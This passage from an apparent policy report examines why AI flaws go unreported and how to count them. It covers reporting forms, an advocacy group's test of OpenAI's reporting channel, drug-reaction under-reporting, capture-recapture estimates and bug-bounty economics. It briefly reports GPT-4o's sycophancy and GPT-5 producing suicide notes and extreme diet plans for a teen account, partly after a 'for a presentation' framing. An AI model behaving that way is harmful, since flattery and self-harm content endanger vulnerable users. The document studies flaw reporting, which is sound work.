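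In 2021, before chatbots became popular, Shen and colleagues gave this kind of informal reporting the name "everyday algorithm auditing". Ordinary users discover harmful behaviour in the systems they use, publicise it and check each other's claims. They can draw on knowledge of their own culture or line of work that a developer's staff may lack. But Shen and colleagues chose cases that were already well known on social media, so we can't tell from their study how many similar problems attracted no attention.

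Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, using a language model to sort the complaints into categories. Users complained most often about validity and reliability, which covers wrong answers and poor performance. The researchers collected top-ranking posts, so the sample was less likely to include complaints that few readers cared about. It also couldn't include people who met a failure and wrote nothing. The study therefore doesn't estimate how often users check a chatbot's answers or report the mistakes they find.

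### Flaws that no single answer reveals

Some flaws are invisible to a user who sees only her own conversation. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 students at an American university to look for harmful output from Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from written descriptions. The students used a website that could show the results of two descriptions side by side. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

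The students worked alone for 40 minutes and submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different descriptions. The website had a feature that encouraged comparison, but no control group worked without it, so the experiment doesn't measure how much it helped. But somebody who only wants a picture of a Pakistani family has no reason to generate one of an Indian family too, so she can't see the difference in quality.

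The students took over 12 minutes on average to submit their first report, even with training, examples and a tool made for the purpose. At $20 an hour, 12 minutes is worth $4, which is 80 times what the user in the five-cent example stands to gain.

The website also showed which topics other students had already covered. By Varian's argument about visible contributions, such a display could lead keen testers to do less. In a survey afterwards, 12 of the 45 students said it had nudged them towards neglected topics instead. Their reports still clustered, with race and gender accounting for 69% of the tags that described who was affected. Because the students took part in a session held for their class, the experiment can't show whether the display would have discouraged people who were free to stay away.

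Participation fell once it became voluntary. Over the next three weeks, the students could discuss the reports on a forum in their spare time, and 17 of the 45 did. Seven of the nine most frequent commenters had submitted only one or two reports. Some people who rarely find flaws may therefore be willing to help verify flaws that others find.

Deng and colleagues also paid 84 online workers to assess the reports. On average, 80% of the workers who looked at a report said they understood why its author considered the output harmful. In a few cases, all the researchers understood the problem but most of the workers didn't. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from members of groups underrepresented among the workers. If so, a developer that decided by majority vote whether an output was harmful could discard the reports that other users were least able to supply.

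### When somebody else is harmed

When an AI system harms someone other than its user, the user suffers no harm that would alert her to the failure. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 publicly reported incidents involving systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Most harmed people or organisations that hadn't been using the system. Some magazines, for example, closed their online submission pages because AI-written stories were overwhelming their editors.

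Malicious use played a part in 198 of the incidents, or 40%. Many involved deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, videos or recordings of real people. The user who makes a deepfake has a negative private stake in a fix, because it would stop him from getting what he wants. The victim has a large stake but may not know which model produced the fake, and a feedback button inside the product doesn't help someone who has never used it. In some cases there may be no central developer to report to. Where the researchers could identify the tool behind fake nude images, it was built on a model anyone can download and run.

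These numbers depend on which incidents become public. Li and colleagues warn that deepfakes may be overrepresented because they are sensational and easy to understand. When it was unclear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed the worst case.

In a 2024 analysis of 639 AI incidents, Velázquez and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the vast majority harmed the person directly interacting with the system. Their analysis covered all kinds of AI and used language models to classify the incidents, whereas Li and colleagues read theirs themselves. The results may differ because of the technology studied or the method used. The share of harm that falls on outsiders is uncertain, but a system for collecting users' complaints would clearly miss many incidents.

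### Finding somewhere to send a report

A user who wants to report a flaw may have several forms to choose from. OpenAI ran two of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, and OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* mentions a third form, for reports under British law. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme. The number of required fields ranged from 4 on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to as many as 20 at CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency.

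Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Having to identify themselves may deter users whose evidence is a private conversation. If a model produces sexual images of children, a user who saves one as evidence may be committing a crime, and few of the systems included any guidance on this.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, security researchers and operators of incident databases. People who file reports wanted simple forms, but those who receive the reports wanted more detail. Developers need to know the model's exact version to reproduce a failure, and whether the user reached it through a website, the programming interface or another company's product. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

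Reporting takes more work when a flaw affects several developers. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. An eight-hour day at $20 an hour costs $160. Suppose a firm expects to lose $500 unless all the affected developers learn of the flaw. If reporting costs $160, the firm waits whenever it thinks the chance that somebody else will report is above 68%. With a single $20 report, it would wait only if it put that chance above 96%. Paperwork therefore deters users with little at stake and also makes free-riding attractive to users who would otherwise have reported the flaw themselves.

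FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, is meant to reduce this work to a single report. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it, and whether it involves sexual material about children. If the third answer is yes, the system gives advice on contacting the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

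The system then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. It uses the description to preselect the developers, security bodies and incident databases that should receive it, and the reporter can change the selection. She can also download the report and send it herself, and the system then keeps no copy.

When the system launched on 1 July 2026, much of the last step was still a demonstration. Reporters could write and download a report and get a list of suitable recipients, but the system delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. Security researchers had tried early versions on flaws they had already found, and their comments led to clearer terms and extra answer options. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the system leads more people to report flaws or developers to fix them faster.

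### One reply to twenty reports

In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested how OpenAI handles users' reports of harmful answers. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers opened a ChatGPT account in the name of a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. On 16 September they held two conversations with GPT-5, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. The next day they picked the 20 answers they considered most harmful, including fictional suicide notes and plans for very low-calorie diets, and reported each one separately through OpenAI's form for users in the European Union.

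The researchers watched the account's email inbox for two weeks and received one reply, on 24 September. It didn't identify the report it was answering or give any next steps. OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the test.

The test was small. All 20 reports came from one account on one day and concerned only two conversations, so OpenAI's staff may have handled them as a single case. The researchers had sometimes told the model that a request was for a presentation, which made harmful answers more likely, though this doesn't excuse a failure to reply. It's also impossible to tell from an inbox whether anybody read the reports or acted on them. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company reviews users' reports and closes them without further action if it finds no violation of the law or its own terms.

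The form may also have been the wrong tool for reporting a flaw in a model. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a help page on the EU's law for online services, says the form is for reporting illegal content and that a report can lead to removal, restriction or "other appropriate action". Removing a harmful answer from one girl's conversation does nothing for the next person who asks the same question. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, the European Commission has since placed ChatGPT under the law's most demanding rules, so the same test might now have a different result.

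A developer that doesn't reply to reports can discourage later ones, even if it acts on every report it receives. Suppose a report costs $20 and nobody else is going to file one. A firm with $500 at stake should report only if it thinks the chance of getting a fix is above 4%, while a firm with $25 at stake needs a chance above 80%. Neither firm can learn the true chance from a developer that doesn't reply, and the second will give up after very little disappointment.

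### From single complaints to a pattern

Even a quick reply to every user might not reveal a widespread flaw. Dai and colleagues propose what they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular system report their experiences with it, and an administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves. The administrator acts if the combined reports meet a condition. For ChatGPT, users might submit transcripts with notes, and OpenAI might restore an earlier version if many transcripts showed the same dangerous behaviour.

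Ordinary flaw reporting and bug bounties usually don't involve looking for patterns across reports, because staff resolve each report separately. Dai and colleagues say the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, works similarly. It passes each customer's complaint to the bank concerned and requires the bank to respond. Academics have found troubling trends across the complaints, but as far as Dai and colleagues know, those trends haven't led to any enforcement or legislation. American health agencies, by contrast, do look for patterns in reports of vaccine side effects.

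Combining reports helps most with flaws that affect a small group. In one of Dai and colleagues' hypothetical examples, a program that writes up doctors' appointments repeatedly makes errors when the visit concerns complications of pregnancy. Suppose the program handles 100,000 visits a month and 1% of them, or 1,000, lead to a complaint. If 500 of the 100,000 visits concern pregnancy complications, they would normally produce five complaints. If a flaw raises the complaint rate for these visits to 4%, they produce 20.

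The total then rises from 1,000 to 1,015, which nobody would notice because it commonly varies by 30 or more in either direction by chance. But complaints from pregnancy visits have quadrupled to 20, a jump that chance would produce less than once in a million months. An administrator will find the flaw by sorting the complaints by type of visit, but probably not by tracking only the total or answering the 20 complaints one at a time.

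It matters who runs the reporting system. A developer can repair its own system and knows when it last changed something, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside body can apply pressure but sees only what people send it. In 2020 and 2021, the software organisation Mozilla used a browser extension to collect people's experiences of YouTube. It found that the site's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted seeing, and that people who didn't speak English were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations as a result.

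Combining reports doesn't give any one user a stronger reason to write one. If an administrator acts only when reports form a pattern, users again face the threshold problem of the volunteer's dilemma.

### Reading the conversations instead

A developer can examine conversations itself instead of relying on volunteers. Dai and colleagues describe Clio, a system Anthropic built for this purpose. Clio uses a standard statistical method to group similar conversations with Claude, and Claude then labels each group. Because nobody has to specify the groups in advance, Anthropic can discover uses its staff hadn't thought to look for.

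Clio could solve the problem of a rare failure that a thousand strangers each see once, because no user has to recognise the failure and nobody can free-ride on anybody else's report. But Clio shows what people talk about with the model, not what they believe went wrong. According to Dai and colleagues, the public descriptions of Clio also covered only fixed batches of conversations, so it was unclear whether it could detect a problem developing over time.

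Some monitoring is meant to catch misbehaving users rather than flaws in the AI system. In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI described human investigators who search for activity that breaks its rules, such as attempts to defraud people, and act against the accounts involved. This may stop a scammer, but the investigators could miss a flaw that harms well-behaved users.

GPT-4o's sycophancy would have been hard to find by looking for unhappy users, because people in the A/B test liked the new version and OpenAI's behavioural data reflected that. Anyone reading the transcripts would have had to judge the answers regardless of how satisfied users seemed. Transcripts also leave out what happens after the conversation. If the model persuades someone to stop taking her medication, she may thank it and log off. If she then becomes ill, OpenAI will learn of it only if she, her family or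 her doctor reports it.

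## How much goes unreported where it has been measured, and could AI flaws be counted the same way?

Drug regulators have long depended on reports from people like that user, her family and her doctor. Clinical trials can easily miss rare side effects, so regulators ask doctors, pharmacists and patients to report harm after a medicine goes on sale. Specialists call such harm an adverse drug reaction and the voluntary report a spontaneous report. Medicine is a useful comparison because researchers can later count the harm that went unreported. A hospital records that a patient's kidneys failed whether or not anyone tells the regulator.

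### Ninety-four per cent

To measure under-reporting, researchers search medical records or question patients to find reactions, then check which ones appear in the official database. If they find 200 reactions and only 12 are in the database, under-reporting is 94%.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. In the middle half of the studies, the rate ranged from 82% to 98%. Hospitals did no better than general practices. Severe reactions were somewhat more likely to be reported, but in 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median unreported was still 85%.

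Reporting rates for severe reactions vary even more between individual studies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 cases over six years reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff reported about 72% of severe skin reactions.

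The lowest figures come from a company that makes eye medicines. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, had staff phone 458 patients in Peru three times each and ask about side effects. They compared the number of reactions per 10,000 daily doses with the number in spontaneous reports to the company from more than a dozen countries. Spontaneous reports captured about 0.006% of the expected reactions to a glaucoma medicine and 0.004% of those to artificial tears. The comparison assumes that patients used every dose the company sold. Every reaction the callers found was mild, and most were irritation or burning already listed in the product information, so the figures mainly show that hardly anybody reports mild irritation from eye drops.

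The benchmark used to measure underreporting can be wrong too. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug‐induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British spontaneous reports of 20 types of drug reaction with hospital statistics. The number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital episodes. A reporting rate can't exceed 100%, so for at least one type of reaction the hospital records must have missed cases or used a different definition.

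Two newer studies from French university hospitals combined both kinds of data for kidney injuries caused by drugs. Rolland, Garnier and colleagues (2021), in *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, estimated that 12.9% of cases in Angers reached the national database. Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, estimated 6.1% for Amiens. Both rates are low even though French law requires health professionals to report such reactions, so a legal duty may achieve little on its own.

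### Noticing and reporting in one number

The 94% under-reporting rate includes reactions that doctors never connected with a drug, as well as any they recognised but didn't report. In Amiens, a pharmacologist went through the records afterwards with a standard questionnaire and counted every case in which a drug was at least a possible cause. The doctors who treated these patients may have blamed an infection or dehydration, and would then have had no reason to report a drug reaction. The rate doesn't show how many reactions went unrecognised and how many were recognised but not reported.

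Reporting rates include reports that are too incomplete to verify. Aung and colleagues cite a Brazilian study of 999 reports, of which only 4.4% contained enough information to judge whether the drug was to blame. Studies in Sweden, the Netherlands, Norway and India found that between 48% and nearly 100% of reports were well documented.

Reported reactions are more likely to be severe or new than unreported ones. In Amiens, 53% of the reported kidney injuries were of the most severe grade, compared with 18% of the unreported ones. Half of the reports on artificial tears described reactions missing from the product information, compared with 2 of the 35 reactions that the callers found. This makes under-reporting less dangerous than it sounds, because a regulator needs to hear about new and severe reactions more than familiar and mild ones.

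Underreporting can also mislead people about what causes the most harm. In Angers, diuretics (drugs that make the body shed water) contributed to about 41% of the kidney injuries found in hospital records, but antibiotics were the drugs most often suspected in the reports. Rolland and colleagues think that doctors rarely report diuretics because the risk is well known and they already manage it. Similarly, a developer that ranked its model's flaws by the number of complaints could put a surprising failure ahead of a familiar one that does more damage.

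A low reporting rate matters more when fewer people are harmed. If each affected person independently has a 6% chance of reporting, a reaction in 1,000 people produces 60 reports on average, which is plenty. With 20 people, the chance that nobody reports is 0.94²⁰, or about 29%. AI flaws that affect a small group of users would be at similar risk of going unreported, even if everyone affected noticed them.

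### Why doctors and patients stay silent

In 1976, Inman proposed a list of reasons for not reporting that became known as the "seven deadly sins", though later versions contain more than seven. Reviewers still use it to sort the answers health professionals give in surveys. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) did so for 65 studies in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, updating a 2009 review by Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues. The table takes the 2009 percentages from Aung and colleagues, and its last column gives the average share of respondents who named each reason.

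| Reason | Studies, 2009 review | Studies, 2023 review | Respondents, 2023 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relies on others** | | | |
| Reporting is not my responsibility | not given | 18.5% | 20.9% |
| **Doubts that one report helps** | | | |
| Indifference: one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 67% | 27.7% | 23.5% |
| Nobody responded to earlier reports | not given | 9.2% | 29.4% |
| **Neither** | | | |
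| Ignorance of what, how or where to report | 95% | 86.2% | 37.8% |
| Lethargy: no time, too much work, forgot | 77% | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Complacency: only safe drugs reach the market | 47% | 46.2% | 28.6% |
| Diffidence: fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 72% | 44.6% | 26.9% |
| Insecurity: impossible to be sure the drug was the cause | 67% | 33.8% | 34.4% |
| No form at hand | not given | 33.8% | 37.4% |

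The percentages measure how often each reason came up across studies, which depends partly on what the surveys asked. They don't measure how many reports each reason prevented. The two reviews also drew on different parts of the world, mainly Europe in 2009 and mainly Asia and Africa in 2023, so the share of studies citing indifference could have fallen from 67% to 28% without anyone's attitude changing.

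Ignorance and lethargy are the main reasons for not reporting in both reviews, and neither depends on what a doctor expects other people to do. A doctor who doesn't know where to send a report won't send one, whether or not she expects her colleagues to. Lethargy resembles the reasoning of the user with five cents at stake. By the time a doctor recognises a reaction, her own patient has already suffered it, so the report mostly protects other doctors' patients. She has little to gain from reporting, so she may put off the form regardless of what her colleagues do.

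Indifference is closer to a collective problem but still isn't free-riding in the usual sense, because a doctor who thinks that one case adds nothing isn't relying on someone else to report. She is like a user whose developer acts only after many complaints, so that one more will probably make no difference. If most doctors reason this way, a pattern that takes many reports to detect won't appear.

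Complacency involves trusting the scientists and officials who tested the drug before its release, rather than other people who might report a problem. A chatbot user makes the same mistake if she assumes that the developer would have removed any dangerous behaviour before launch. Convincing her that no other user has reported the problem wouldn't help, because she doesn't believe there is one.

That leaves the people who say that reporting isn't their responsibility. On a hospital ward, a doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist may all see the same reaction, and each may think that another should fill in the form. This is the volunteer's dilemma with three players instead of a million. In Diekmann's version, most of the harm from adding players comes with the first ten, yet fewer than a fifth of the studies mention this reason. A nurse who gives it may also mean that reporting is a doctor's duty,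 whether or not the doctor is likely to do it.

The surveys could underestimate free-riding. Inman's list has no entry for "a colleague will report it", and few people like to admit to leaving work to others. A doctor who truthfully cites lack of time might still have found ten minutes if she had known that nobody else would report. Another common answer suggests that doctors rely on existing reports. In one survey that Aung and colleagues cite, 76% of physicians said that one reason for not reporting a reaction was that it was already well known. That can be sensible, since another report of a documented problem often adds little, but a doctor can also be wrong about what the regulator knows.

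The surveys show that other obstacles are common enough to keep reporting low by themselves. None of them tested for free-riding, which would require changing what doctors believed about their colleagues and then watching whether they reported. García-Abeijon and colleagues also point to some evidence from remedies. Training sessions, electronic forms and payments all raised reporting, though the effect of training faded with time. These remedies address knowledge, effort or reward, but their success doesn't prove that free-riding is absent, because a doctor who finds reporting easier also has less reason to leave it to a colleague.

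Patients are probably a better comparison for chatbot users than doctors are, since they have no professional duty to report and have suffered the harm themselves. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 studies of why patients don't report. Ignorance appeared in ten of them, named by between 11% and 73% of respondents. Complacency and lethargy appeared in six each. At most 17% of respondents blamed lethargy, so filling in the form seems a smaller obstacle for patients than not knowing that it exists or that their experience qualifies.

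Some patients said that reporting was the job of health professionals. But the doctors' own answers suggest that a patient who tells her doctor and does nothing more is relying on somebody who probably won't report it. Costa and colleagues don't say how many patients gave this answer, so it's hard to know how much reporting it prevents. A chatbot user may similarly assume that the developer reads every conversation and has already seen the failure.

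### A reward for confessing

People in American aviation have a personal incentive to report safety problems. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can describe hazards and mistakes in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and removes identifying details from the reports. Under FAA policy, someone who unintentionally breaks a rule can normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence by reporting the event within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

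A pilot who has strayed from her assigned altitude therefore benefits from filing her own report, even if the controller and her co-pilot also file one. Because she can't get this benefit from someone else's report, she is less tempted to wait for others to act, as people are in a volunteer's dilemma. The benefit also gives people more reason to report when nobody else is involved and they would otherwise stay silent because they have little personally at stake.

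The arrangement works less well for ordinary users of AI systems, because a promise not to punish matters only to someone who fears punishment, such as a researcher who broke a developer's terms of use to find a flaw. A user who gets a wrong answer about her medication has done nothing wrong, so the promise gives her no extra reason to report it.

A large volume of aviation reports shows that people know about the system and trust it enough to use it. It doesn't show what share of mistakes they report, because nobody has a list of the unreported ones. A rise in reports about altitude errors doesn't prove that flying has become more dangerous, since there may have been more flights or pilots may have become more worried about penalties. Events for which somebody could be blamed are also probably overrepresented.

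### Reports per million conversations

Counting reports but not opportunities to report is often called the missing denominator problem. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues, 2026) used the number of patients with at least one outpatient prescription as the denominator for drug reaction reports. The rate rose from 4.1 reports per 10,000 patients in 2012 to 12.6 in 2020, and more than doubled between 2017 and 2018.

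The jump came mainly from consumers' reports of reactions that weren't serious, not from German medicines becoming twice as harmful. Dubrall and colleagues attribute it mostly to a European rule that, after a transition period ending in November 2017, required drug companies to forward such reports to the European database. Many people may already have been complaining to the companies. The rate for serious reactions stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 until 2020, then fell to 2.5 in 2021.

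Dubrall and colleagues suspect that older estimates of under-reporting are out of date because reporting has changed so much. That is plausible for mild reactions, but the flat rate of reports for serious ones gives little reason to think reporting of them has improved, unless serious reactions have become rarer.

Public attention can affect the number of reports, as the example of vaccines shows. Dubrall and colleagues excluded reports that named a vaccine as a suspected cause. These made up about 41% of all German reports from 2012 to 2021, a period that included the first year of mass vaccination against Covid-19. Physicians' reports about other medicines fell in 2021. One suggested explanation is that health professionals were short of time or prioritized reactions to the new vaccines. If so, heavy reporting about one product can coincide with underreporting of others, and a scandal over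 one kind of AI failure might similarly reduce reports of other kinds.

A developer could publish the number of flaw reports per million conversations. Suppose reports rise from 400 to 600 a month while conversations rise from 100 million to 200 million. The rate falls from 4 per million to 3, either because the model has improved or because its users have become less willing to report flaws, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The rate also depends on what counts as a conversation. If automated requests count, a program that makes a thousand of them raises the number of conversations without adding a person who might report a flaw.

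To estimate under-reporting, the developer would have to search for failures itself, as the callers in Peru did. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find a reportable failure in 20 of them, a rate of 2,000 per million. If users file three reports per million conversations, they report about one failure in 670. Outsiders could do the same calculation only if the developer gave them the conversations and the totals.

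A random sample of conversations works for common failures, but a sample of 10,000 would probably contain no example of a one-in-a-million failure. Estimating how many rare flaws remain requires a method that doesn't depend on observing each one.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists developed such a method to count animals. They catch a first batch, mark the animals, release them and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of the population. Medical researchers use the same method, which they call capture-recapture, with lists of patients instead of traps.

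Suppose two independent teams test the same AI model. The first finds 60 flaws and the second finds 50, of which 15 are also on the first team's list. The first team has thus found 15 of the second team's 50 flaws, or 30%. If it found the same share of all flaws, the total must be 60 / 0.3 = 200. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws and m of them are the same,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 50 / 15 = 200

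Between them, the teams have found 60 + 50 − 15 = 95 different flaws, so an estimated 105 remain unfound. A smaller overlap would suggest that more remain. The estimate depends on counting duplicate reports, so a bug bounty programme that discards them without keeping a record can't make it.

The French hospital studies used the same calculation. In Amiens, researchers found 445 drug-induced kidney injuries in hospital records and 36 in the national database of spontaneous reports, with 27 in both. The estimated total is 445 × 36 / 27, or about 593. The two lists together contained 454 cases, so about 139 were in neither. In Angers, the lists had 460 and 67 cases, with 59 in both. Rolland and colleagues used a version of the formula that corrects for small-sample bias and estimated a total of 521, with 53 in neither list.

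With only 15 shared flaws, chance alone makes the estimate for the AI model imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 130 to 260. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, a study that applied the method to infections, sets out the conditions it also needs. The population must stay the same, researchers must be able to tell which cases are on both lists, the lists must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list.

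Developers can meet the first condition by giving both teams the same frozen version of the model. Matching the lists is harder. The French researchers could use a standard definition of acute kidney injury, based largely on blood levels of a waste product, and even then about a third of the hospital stays coded as kidney injury in Angers didn't meet it. AI flaws have no such definition. If one team gets dangerous advice by asking in French and the other by asking for a poem, they may have found one flaw or two. If strict staff recognise only 10 of the 15 matches, the estimate rises to 300 flaws, and if generous staff count 20, it falls to 150.

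### When both teams find the easy flaws

The condition that every flaw be equally easy to find almost certainly doesn't hold for AI models. Testers read the same papers and try the same tricks, so they tend to find the same obvious failures. This makes the overlap between their findings too large and the estimate of total flaws too low.

Suppose the model has 440 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find and 420 are hard. Each team finds 15 of the easy ones, and the first team also finds 45 hard flaws while the second finds 35. If the teams work independently, they share on average about 11 easy flaws (20 × 0.75 × 0.75) and about 4 hard ones (45 × 35 / 420). The first team therefore reports 60 flaws, the second reports 50, and about 15 are on both lists, as before. The formula again gives 200, but 345 flaws remain unfound instead of 105.

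The three totals would not reveal the error. The kidney studies probably contain it too, because doctors reported severe cases more often and hospital staff may also have been more likely to record them. If so, there were more cases than the researchers estimated, and the true reporting rates were lower than 6.1% and 12.9%.

The formula will also give far too high a total if the teams find hardly any of the same flaws, as may happen when one specialises in computer security and the other in medical advice. A developer therefore has a reason to hire similar teams if it wants to look safe, or different ones if it wants a large testing budget.

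If the flaws can be sorted by difficulty, estimating each group separately removes much of the error. In the example, the estimates are 20 easy flaws and 420 hard ones. A third team also helps, because researchers can then check whether two of the lists overlap more than they should. *Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in Tuscany Region, Italy, 2016–2017*, a study of a bacterial infection, took both precautions by using three sources, allowing for dependence between each pair, and adjusting for patients' age, sex and place of treatment. For an AI model, the equivalent adjustments might be for the language of the request, its subject and the skill needed to trigger the failure.

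Even a perfect estimate would count all flaws equally. A model with 105 unfound spelling mistakes is safer than one with a single unfound way to leak its users' conversations, so the estimate is most useful within one class of serious flaws. But the lists of flaws in that class will be short, and the overlap between them even smaller.

### Planting flaws on purpose

A developer can estimate how many flaws testers miss by planting known flaws in a test copy of the model and counting how many they find. Suppose it plants 20, and the testers find 12 of them, or 60%, along with 90 real flaws. If they also found 60% of the real flaws, there are 90 / 0.6 = 150 in total, and 60 remain undiscovered.

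The developer knows exactly which flaws it planted, but they may be easier or harder to find than real ones. If testers found 60% of the planted flaws but only 30% of the real ones, the developer would estimate 150 real flaws when there were 300. People can also plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, and the most worrying kinds may be ones nobody has imagined.

Planted flaws also let a developer measure noticing separately from reporting, which reaction databases can't do. Suppose 1,000 volunteers use a copy of a chatbot that occasionally makes a harmless but recognisable mistake, such as giving the wrong year for a famous event. If questions afterwards show that 300 of them noticed the mistake and 15 reported it, then 70% of the volunteers missed it, and 95% of those who noticed it didn't report it. The developer could also record how long its staff took to verify the reports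 and whether their fix worked.

The same experiment could test for free-riding. The researchers would tell half of the volunteers, chosen at random, that they were the only person using their copy, and truthfully tell the other half that hundreds shared theirs. If sole users who noticed the mistake reported it much more often than sharers who noticed it, the expectation that somebody else would act could explain the sharers' silence. If both groups reported it equally often, that explanation would be unlikely. The mistake would have to be harmless, and the volunteers would have to know they were in a study, which might make them more attentive than people who only want an answer.

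## What do bug bounties buy, and can they cope with automated reports?

A user with five cents at stake won't spend $20 worth of time reporting a flaw for free, but she may well do it for $500. With a bug bounty, the developer pays the first person who sends in a valid report, and the fix still benefits everybody.

The reward also gives a bounty hunter a reason to hurry, because she loses it if somebody else reports the flaw first. The small firm in the volunteer's dilemma had a reason to wait for somebody else to report it. A bounty can therefore lead to too many reports instead of too few.

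### Ten hunters, one reward

Suppose a developer offers a reward R for a certain flaw, and m equally able people each spend c looking for it. Each has the same chance of being first, so each can expect R/m on average. More people will join the search as long as R/m is greater than c, and entry therefore stops near

m = R/c

If searching for a flaw takes $3,000 worth of each person's time, a $30,000 reward attracts ten people to the same flaw. Together they spend $30,000 worth of time, as much as the reward, and nine of them earn nothing. If the developer pays nothing for flaws of that kind, nobody looks for them for money.

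Some duplicated searching is worthwhile because any one hunter might fail. Suppose each hunter spends $3,000 on the search and has a 30% chance of finding the flaw, and that fixing it is worth $50,000 to users as a whole. A fifth hunter raises the chance that somebody finds it from 76% to 83%, which is worth about $3,600 to users. A sixth would add only about $2,500, so five is the best number. But a $30,000 reward attracts nine, because each newcomer counts the chance of beating a rival to the money as a gain. A reward of about $19,000 would attract five. Below $10,000 nobody would search, since even a lone hunter would expect to earn less than the $3,000 cost.

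Duplicated work was already common in bug bounties before AI tools made searching easier. According to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022), duplicates made up 30–40% of submissions, and researchers could spend weeks on a flaw that someone else had already reported. Many responded by rushing to newly opened programmes, where the easy flaws were still available.

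One proposal for avoiding overpayment is a reward that starts low and rises over time. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) describes a version by Ozment in which only the first reporter gets paid, so a finder who waits for a higher reward risks losing it to a rival. The developer would learn roughly how hard the flaw was to find. But a finder who felt sure nobody else knew of the flaw would keep waiting, leaving users exposed.

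Hunters may also stay away because they doubt there is anything left to find. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes that organisations insert bugs into their own software to make a bounty more effective. The planted bugs would assure hunters that the search can pay, and they could also help a developer estimate how much its testers miss.

### Do higher rewards bring in more flaws?

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme by up to 200% for the most serious flaws. The rewards had barely changed since 2013. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) tested the effect in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* by comparing the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July. They counted vulnerabilities after Google's staff had removed duplicates, and ended the comparison in 2024 because AI tools became popular among hunters the following year.

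After Google raised its rewards, it received reports of about 13 more vulnerabilities a month, a rise of roughly 37%. The statistical tests leave some doubt about whether the higher rewards caused this overall rise, but the increase in high-value flaws was clearer. Experienced researchers turned to more valuable targets. The number of newcomers didn't rise, but a few were highly productive.

Other major programmes hadn't raised their rewards, so some of these newcomers may have moved their effort from another company's software. If so, the public gained less than Google did. Wang and colleagues, who were all affiliated with Google, also think such shifts between programmes are likely.

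An earlier study by Sridhar and Ng found that the supply of reports on the bounty platform HackerOne responded only weakly to the size of rewards, and concluded that hunters were motivated mainly by things other than money. The two results are compatible if most hunters care about reputation or enjoy the work while a small group of experts goes where the pay is best. The entry model describes only that small group, so its prediction that nobody looks for flaws that carry no reward is too strong.

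### What AI developers pay for

OpenAI has run a bug bounty program for security vulnerabilities since April 2023. It had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, and 409 by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The third year therefore brought almost as many rewarded submissions as the first two combined. At the start of that year, OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced an increase in the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000. The higher reward may have contributed, but OpenAI's products and the bounty hunters' tools were also changing.

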